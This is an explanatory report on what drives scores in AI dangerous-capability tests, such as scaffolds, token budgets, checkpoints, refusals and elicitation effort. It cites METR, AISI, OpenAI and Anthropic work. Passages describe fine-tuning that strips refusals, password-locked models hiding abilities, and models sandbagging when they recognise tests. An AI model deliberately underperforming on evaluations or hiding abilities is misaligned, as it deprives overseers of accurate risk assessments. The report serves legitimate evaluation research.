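The result is good evidence that the products have no large advantage on these tasks, but the estimates are noisy, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. METR's researcher thought that small changes to the products, such as an instruction not to give up early, might moderately improve their results. The test also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that OpenAI had adapted for Codex. The researcher doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a 50% increase could matter for a model close to a threshold.

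The token budget could also have affected the results. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. Since the results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near the limit, METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

Some of the failures arose because the products were used outside their normal setting. Programmers usually watch Claude Code and Codex at work and step in when something goes wrong, but METR's tasks have no human user. GPT-5 in Codex still often finished by offering to do further work for a user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan that had turned out badly. In one task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them through an automatic script without printing the answers.

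METR had also chosen its own scaffold to suit each model. Its preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. The products were therefore compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for each model.

### The GAIA comparison

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts at 53 easier and 86 harder questions. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that required the model to write a full plan before using any tools. Starace published his predictions in advance.

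The scaffold had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 28 points higher on the harder questions in the planner-actor-rater scaffold (84%) than in ReAct (56%). For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. The best of three scores will nearly always beat the worst by a few points by chance, so the effect on GPT-5.5 may be very small.

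Starace calculated the 28-point difference without the many runs interrupted by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, which mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. With those runs counted as failures, the difference was 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the others, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The two scaffolds that shared the same tools had almost the same effect on Opus 4.7, so much of the 28 points could come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. Starace had also switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, which may have made an explicit planning step more useful than usual.

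### Models and scaffolds on leaderboards

Single comparisons can't show how much scaffolds matter in general, so several groups have looked at whole leaderboards. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used HAL's results for 18 models and the cost of each run. After allowing for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation in scores than models did. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the price. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved from HAL's general scaffold to a specialist one.

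*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found nearly the opposite. It analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified and divided the variation in ability between the model, the scaffold and the particular combination of the two. Over all the runs, models accounted for 53% and scaffolds for 38%, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could not really separate the two. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped properly, models accounted for 81%, scaffolds for 14% and combinations for 5%. With so few runs, the scaffolds' share could be anything from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench, which had much more data, the shares were 88% for models, 8% for scaffolds and 4% for combinations.

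The two analyses measure different things, and neither percentage applies to scaffolds in general. More capable models tend to cost more, so Gundlach and colleagues may have removed part of the models' advantage by adjusting for price. They also compared most scaffolds with HAL's general one, and a weak baseline makes every alternative look important. Bulut's runs cover three years of submissions, during which models improved enormously, and the more the models in a sample differ, the more of the variation they account for.

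HAL's results also vary a great deal between benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how closely the rankings of models under two scaffolds would match, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. A tester who finds that the scaffold hardly matters on one set of tasks therefore can't assume that this holds for other tasks.

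### Possible explanations

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the quality of the scaffolds compared, since large differences usually involve at least one scaffold that suited the model badly. HAL's team suspects that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered Opus 4.5. When researchers compare several good, recent scaffolds, the differences are often small. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of long AI research tasks, tested three current models, each in Claude Code, its developer's own product and the open-source scaffold OpenCode. Each model's best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and the models stayed in the same order. Average scores varied somewhat more, so a good scaffold may mainly make a model more reliable.

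Epoch AI thinks scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and results on SWE-bench Verified fit this view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across scaffolds, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Starace found the same pattern among Anthropic's models on GAIA's easier questions when he left out the interrupted runs. Scores differed between scaffolds by 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, however, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points.

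A likely reason is that a strong model can do easy tasks in almost any scaffold but needs a good one for difficult tasks. Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to include tasks at the edge of what a model can do, so testers shouldn't count on the problem disappearing as models improve.

Developers may also train a model to work in their own scaffold. Anthropic could use Claude Code during training while adjusting the product to suit how the model behaves. HAL's team offers this as a possible explanation for the jump in Opus 4.5's score, and Gundlach and colleagues discuss it too, but neither has direct evidence. METR's result and the 58.0% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code suggest that any such advantage does not carry over to every kind of task. Results from older models show that a scaffold can suit one developer's model and not another's. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best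 result, 53%, in an agent made by the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

Part of a scaffold's apparent effect may come from the number of attempts or the computing budget. Some scaffolds generate several solutions and select one, and others let the model work for longer. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A token cap between those figures would have made the second scaffold look much worse.

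### Token and time budgets

Every agent test has a budget, if only because the tester can't wait for ever. The limit may apply to tokens, turns, hours or dollars, and it's hard to convert one into another. Even two token limits may not be comparable. A scaffold normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so the model reads the early parts again and again. If each turn adds a tokens, the total after n turns is

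a × n(n + 1)/2

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 turns contains 100,000 tokens of text but uses about 5 million, because the model processes all the earlier text again on each turn. A cap of 2.5 million would end the run after about 70 turns. Companies that serve models can store, or cache, the earlier text and charge less for processing it again. In its SWE-bench test, Epoch AI allows 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached ones. The 100-turn run would stay well below both limits, but a cap of 2 million on all tokens would stop it early.

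The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied computing budgets in the most detail. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than most published tests allow. They used a simple ReAct-style scaffold with compaction and ran each task five times under each condition. On the five general benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, sometimes with feedback on whether they were right. A run counted as a success if any answer was correct, so the scores are closer to pass@k than to a single attempt.

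| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond usual budget | Still rising at the largest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some models |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mainly newer models |
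| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | A few models |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | | 50 million | | All ten models |
| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | | 100 million | | Three of five models |

The researchers treated a score as level if it was rising by less than one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench understates how fast scores were rising, because 10 million tokens is not much more than the usual 7.3 million. The gain is equivalent to about 9 points for a tenfold increase. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about one point, so those scores had nearly levelled off. FrontierMath's large gain is less certain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems.

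Performance on cyberattack tasks generally showed no sign of levelling off as the computing budget grew. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, probably because it could not complete the remaining steps, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. In an earlier study of seven models on The Last Ones and a simulated industrial control system, AISI found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get these gains.

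AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular published in March 2026, found that success rates rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget. Each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, it gains about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If a capability threshold were set at 20%, the model would cross it at around 14 million tokens. Two developers could then test the same model against the same threshold and reach opposite conclusions because one stopped at 10 million tokens and the other at 20 million.

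Attackers could afford the larger budgets. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Testing is expensive mainly because testers have to repeat many tasks several times, which an attacker with one target doesn't need to do. A low token limit in a cyber evaluation therefore creates an elicitation gap that a realistic attacker could close for a few dollars.

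Time horizons are especially sensitive to the token budget, because tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. A cap therefore first cuts off the longest tasks, which a model would need to complete to show a long time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

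METR found that quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 made little difference on software tasks. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. Where feedback is weak or slow, the model has little to guide further effort. This could make budgets less important for written questions about biology than for cyberattacks, although HealthBench is only indirect evidence. The effect also varies within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets helped models solve more hacking tasks on the Cybench benchmark but brought no meaningful gain on a test of investigating attacks.

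### One standard scaffold or the best for each model

Epoch AI recommends comparing models with a standard scaffold, but measuring the most they can do with leading products such as Claude Code. This is a problem for safety tests, which often have to serve both purposes.

Bulut separated a scaffold's general effect from its effect on particular models. When two models share a scaffold, the general effect cancels out, so even a poor standard scaffold can rank models correctly if it lowers all their scores equally. The CORE-Agent scaffold lowered them unequally and ranked Opus 4.5 below Opus 4.1. In a threshold decision, the general effect does not cancel out, because the developer compares one model's score with a fixed number.

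A standard scaffold makes results easier to compare and repeat. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, runs every model with identical public code. Its developers avoid commercial products because nobody else can repeat an old test once a company updates its product. But testers who keep the same scaffold will increasingly understate what new models can do, as HAL found. If they replace it, they have to retest the old models or give up the comparison with them, as Epoch AI did for many of its earlier results.

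Choosing the best scaffold for each model creates a different risk. If a tester tries several scaffolds and reports the highest score, some of that score will be luck. With two equally good scaffolds and a standard error of 3 points on each result, the higher result will be 1.7 points too high on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group avoids this by choosing and adjusting the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then running the measurement on a larger, separate set. METR's time horizons therefore compare models that each had a suitable scaffold, not models in identical conditions, and how fair the comparison is depends on how evenly METR searched for scaffolds across models.

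To keep some of its published trends comparable across models, AISI caps cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do. Without the cap, models would solve so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The resulting figures are reasonable for tracking progress from one model to the next, but they would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe to release.

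Testers can largely avoid the dilemma over budgets by doing a single long run and publishing a curve of what the model had achieved at every smaller budget. Readers can then compare models at any point on the curve. It slightly understates what models can do with small budgets, since a model that knows it has few tokens left may hurry to submit an answer. This method doesn't work for scaffolds, because they have no natural order and a run in one is weak evidence of what would have happened in another.

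The alternative is to run each model in several scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues show why extra tasks are no substitute. Let V be the variance between models and P the variance from particular combinations of model and scaffold. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking based on n scaffolds cannot exceed

V/(V + P/n)

If P is half of V, the limit is 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.86 with three. On HAL's benchmarks, adding any number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

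The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists some models both in their developer's product and in a neutral scaffold called Terminus 2. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code. In Terminus 2, Fable 5 scored 80.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%. A different model led in each comparison, but both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

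## The version of the model tested and the effort spent on it

Two testers can use the same scaffold and budget but test different versions of a model under the same name. Safety testing often starts before training ends, on an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). A tester may also use a helpful-only version, or the finished product with its safeguards on.

METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max illustrates the practical difficulty of testing the right version of a model. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI said that the second was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after the warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. If OpenAI had found the bug a week later, METR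 might already have reported on a faulty model.

A late checkpoint can be an adequate substitute for the released model in testing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two gpt-oss models. They considered its abilities similar to the released model's, but warned that their figures were not exactly comparable with those in the model card.

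Academic research often tests models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the typical paper trailed the best model by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Policymakers who use published research to check a developer's claims will therefore tend to see results that understate what the best models can do.

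### Refusals scored as failures

Most graders give no marks for a refusal. If the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, then

measured score = accuracy on answered questions × (1 − refusal rate)

A model that gets 60% of its answers right but refuses 40% of the questions scores 36%. A tester who knows the refusal rate can divide that score by 0.6, the share of questions answered, to recover the 60%. But this assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be the hardest or most dangerous ones. Without that assumption, the tester knows only that the model could have scored between 36% and 76%, and so can't tell whether it would have reached a threshold of 50%.

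An extreme case comes from Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20%. After the researchers trained the model to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above the experts. They attribute most of its improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting it use a web browser.

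Refusals barely affected the cybersecurity results. The original gpt-oss never refused the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so the researchers used the ordinary version of o3 for comparison.

A developer may have to make a helpful-only model specially, because companies often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, which leaves no finished version without refusals. Wallace and colleagues made theirs by continuing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

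### Tests before and after mitigations

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI made the fullest case for testing models both with and without safeguards. The paper defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation model as one with refusal training or filters. It compares OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

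The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions of the models, so they estimated the models' ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem. These questions test knowledge that could help with chemical weapons but are mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

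On the multiple-choice questions, o1 and GPT-4o scored 70 to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three models complied with 10 to 15%. A tester who used only the dangerous requests and scored refusals as failures would have given o1 a score of at most 15%, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 had far more knowledge of chemistry.

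With 39 requests, 10 to 15% is only four to six answers, so the study can't rank the three more cautious models on compliance. GPT-4o's result is too different from theirs to be chance. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary by the same researchers, stresses that the thresholds they applied, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, were arbitrary and purely illustrative.

Researchers could test the effect of removing refusals directly on Meta's Llama models because the weights are public. They fine-tuned each model on just 55 harmful requests paired with detailed answers.

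| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refusals of dangerous requests | Accuracy on dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 18% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 15% → 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 15% → 23% |

The fine-tuning removed most refusals and left the models' knowledge intact. But accuracy on the dangerous requests hardly changed, which is odd because the models were answering more of them. Taken at face value, the scores mean that the 8B model was right on 90% of the requests it answered before fine-tuning and 16% afterwards. The automatic grader is probably at fault, since for some models it counted more correct answers than the refusal rate allowed. Testing a helpful-only model is of limited use if the grader can't judge its answers. Bowen and colleagues trust the multiple-choice results more.

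Bowen and colleagues defend testing both versions against the objection that a developer needs to show only that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that it reliably refuses to use it. They argue that refusal tests on a harmless model help predict whether the safeguards will hold on a more dangerous successor, and that ability tests on a well-guarded model show what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards.

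Only a test without safeguards makes much sense for a capability threshold, because developers use the threshold to decide whether they need strong safeguards. If refusals keep a model's score below the threshold, the developer could wrongly conclude that the safeguards producing those refusals are unnecessary.

### Reasoning effort

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, so a score applies to a model at a particular setting. Published research often omits this setting. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check reported whether reasoning was on or off.

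The level of reasoning effort can also change how much other improvements help. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Changing only the instruction about when the agent should hand control back raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. A developer that tunes its prompt at one level of effort can't assume the same benefit at another.

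Equal scores at every effort level don't prove that effort is irrelevant. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software tasks. On each task, the model scored the same at all five levels, although the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on one task. The model got full marks on the first task at its default setting, so more effort couldn't raise its score. On the second, it failed the same two items at every level, and errors in the grading code caused both failures.

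### How much elicitation effort is worth

Testers must also decide how much work to put into a model. They can read failed runs, rewrite prompts, repair tools, adjust the scaffold or fine-tune the model on similar tasks. All of this takes staff time, which testers rarely divide equally among models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received two to three engineer-weeks of development. The other models got less, so some of them may be more capable than their measured time horizons suggest.

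Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put a value on such improvements. Suppose a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the help of a new technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to match it. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the test score as much as five times the training compute would have. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Including solved examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one language benchmark. Teaching a model to use a web browser had a gain of more than 13 on a question-answering test and used about 0.01% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of that compute.

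By those figures, a single technique that Anthropic had not used in testing could have exhausted the company's original sixfold safety buffer, at least on tasks that suited the technique. But the figures are rough estimates that Davidson and colleagues drew from other researchers' results, and they had little confidence in any individual one. Gains also varied widely between tasks. One kind of fine-tuning produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks.

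Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what extra effort would add now. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow area. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. Failure after such fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of inability than failure after some changes to the prompt. However, abilities that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to recover than those that testers miss.

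Extra work on hacking barely improved gpt-oss's scores. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. They also tried having it imitate a stronger model's successful runs, and having it choose the best of several possible actions at each step. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. The model had already had extensive training as an agent, and a few hundred more hacking tasks did not fix these weaknesses.

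### The dispute over RE-Bench

Anthropic and METR got very different results when they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR designed. A score of 0 matches the basic solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's. Anthropic's system card for the model reports an average of 0.24 on a modified set of four tasks.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who follows AI companies' safety tests, compared this with results for the previous model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had scored that model at 0.21 on the four tasks, but METR had scored it at 0.51. The difference between the two testers' scores was ten times as large as the difference between the two models. He argued that if weaker elicitation explained most of the gap between the testers, Anthropic's results meant very little, and that the company should have discussed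 the discrepancy. Anthropic said only that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's and that it aimed to reduce them.

The figures don't show how much of the gap was due to elicitation. Anthropic had modified the tasks, and the testers may have differed in hardware, time limits or how they combined several attempts into one score. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he had not investigated it. Anthropic also made very few attempts at some tasks, only four in one case.

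If the two versions of the tasks were about equally hard and METR's score was not inflated by picking the best attempts, Anthropic understated the older model's ability by about 0.3. It probably understated the newer model's ability too, since it presumably tested both in much the same way. In that case, the small improvement from 0.21 to 0.24 is weak evidence that the newer model was barely better, because a poor setup can lower both scores.

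None of this proves that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had crossed a threshold. Even 0.51 is well below the expert score, and Anthropic also relied on other tests. The model passed 23% of hard software repairs, far below the 50% threshold. It came much closer on a data-cleaning task, where it succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts and needed 6 to reach the 20% threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed in 4 or fewer of 30 attempts about a quarter of the time. Moderately better elicitation could have changed the data-cleaning result.

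### What METR asks developers to confirm

Outside testers usually have less time than the developer and know less about the model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions on the second day of its two-week evaluation. OpenAI confirmed, among other things, that

- it had not artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring;
- it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools that it knew would drastically improve performance;
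- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. If OpenAI was honest and well informed, the statements rule out some serious errors, but they can't rule out a technique that OpenAI had not discovered. The word "drastically" also does not exclude techniques that would help moderately.

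The model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex on a slightly different set of tasks, even though OpenAI had made this model for Codex. METR then checked its work by reading many failed runs of an earlier checkpoint, and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of 28%. Reading failed runs is tedious, but testers who skip it will tend to report lower scores.

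A model that recognises a test can also lower its score by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing group Apollo Research have shown that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability.

### Matching effort to the threat

The right amount of elicitation depends on what an attacker could do with the model. Someone using a hosted model can change the prompt, build a scaffold and try jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past refusals), but only through the developer's interface. The developer can monitor this use and close accounts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and the developer can't take it back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should test what attackers could do with a model before release if they will have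 no control afterwards, and should keep monitoring models that they host. It also recommends that they publish each score as a lower bound, with the conditions used to obtain it.

Some hosted models fall in between. Bowen and colleagues noted that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, which made its safeguards easy to remove. A developer that offers such a service, or that thinks someone might steal its weights, has good reason to test a fine-tuned version as well.

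Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned it with OpenAI's own training methods to improve its biology and hacking skills. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, data on harmful tasks and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat a helpful-only version of o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even after this fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either area.

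The researchers say a determined attacker might still do better, because their own training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker could train the model on biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That many attempts is feasible mainly where failures go unnoticed.

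OpenAI also tested how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from other open-weight models. It deliberately put less effort into the comparison models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which it did not fine-tune. It therefore probably understated what they could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This error favors caution in OpenAI's release decision, but the same figures would mislead a reader who used them to rank the four models.

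## What developers' reports disclose about dangerous-capability tests

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Some of the tests in the two cards had the same names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran its dangerous-capability evaluations on Mythos 5.1, the less restricted configuration. It kept this arrangement for their successors, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

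### Biology

Both companies test whether a model could help people with basic training make a known weapon, and whether it could help experts develop a new one. In the table, "not stated" means that the company's description of the test in that card omits the item. VCT is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses. AAV is a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells, and its capsid is its outer shell.

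| Test and subset | Format | Scaffold and tools | Attempts and scoring | Budget | Model version | Human comparison | Indicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: long-form virology, 2 tasks | Agent plans a long process | Not stated | End-to-end score; attempts not stated | Not stated | Helpful-only or final, not specified | None | Above 0.80 |
| Anthropic: VCT | Multiple choice, with images | Not stated | Average of several trials, number not stated | Not stated | Helpful-only or final, not specified | Expert average, 22.1% | 22.1% |
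| Anthropic: DNA screening, 10 pathogens | Design task | Not stated | Five criteria; number of trials not stated | Not stated | Helpful-only or final, not specified | None | All criteria for all 10 |
| Anthropic: RNA design | Predict scores, then design sequences | GPU, Python libraries | 8 attempts, averaged | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens | Final | 57 people | 75th percentile; best person |
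| Anthropic: AAV capsid, 1,000 sequences | Predict which shells assemble | GPU, no internet | 8 attempts per condition, averaged | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens | Final | None | Better than a standard protein model |
| OpenAI: VCT, 322 questions | Choose every true statement | Not stated | All or nothing; runs not stated | Estimated cost only | Astra, with refusals | 36 virologists | 31% |
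| OpenAI: ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Short answer | Not stated | Runs not stated | Not stated | Astra, with refusals | 19 scientists | 54% |
| OpenAI: tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Four options | Not stated | Runs not stated | Not stated | Astra, with refusals | Expert consensus | 80% |
| OpenAI: TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Short answer | Not stated | Runs not stated | Not stated | Astra, with refusals | 12 scientists | 36.4% |
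| OpenAI: AAV capsid, 1,100 sequences | Predict how well shells assemble | Python, web search | Runs not stated | Not stated | Astra | None | 0.600 |
| OpenAI: three new prediction tests | Predict laboratory results | Stated for one of three | Runs not stated | Not stated | Astra and helpful-only | None | One for each test |

The last column gives the score that each company treats as a warning sign. Anthropic calls it a "benchmark of notable capability" and OpenAI calls it an "indicative threshold". A model can pass several of these scores without the company deciding that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

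Anthropic developed its RNA and AAV tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, and describes them in enough detail for someone with the data to try to repeat them closely. The RNA test also compares the model with people fairly, because people had two to three hours for the task and the model had two hours of tool use. However, Anthropic's chart leaves out individual runs that scored below the median person, so readers can't see how badly the worst attempts went.

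Anthropic says much less about the three older tests and refers readers to its previous cards, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is also unclear which version of the model produced the new scores. Refusals had lowered the model's results on these tests, so Anthropic took "several scores" from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but it doesn't say which ones. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic appears to say that all the results come from the final snapshot.

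The helpful-only version may be worse at science than the released model. Experts who worked with it noticed that it presented guesses as facts, made errors of scale and lacked new ideas. Anthropic relied on such weaknesses when it judged that the model could not replace rare experts, but it suspects they are somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with a little less confidence.

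### Two ways to count a refusal

OpenAI tested a version of Astra that still refused some questions, and published two scores for each of the four tests of its ability to help novices. The lower score counts refusals as wrong, and the higher score counts them as correct. Readers can use the two scores to calculate Astra's accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Test | No credit for refusals | Refusals count as correct | Accuracy on answered questions | Indicative score |
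|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60.2% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43.1% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86.4% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

How refusals are counted changes the outcome only on the tacit knowledge test, which covers practical know-how that people rarely write down. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. It scored below the indicative score if refusals count as failures, but above it if they count as correct or if Astra would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

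Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution when a developer is deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but it makes scores a poor way to compare models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

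### Benchmarks and exercises with people

In its 2025 review of biology tests, Epoch AI found that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Benchmark results are relatively easy for outsiders to compare across companies, but they give less information about what a person could do with a model's help.

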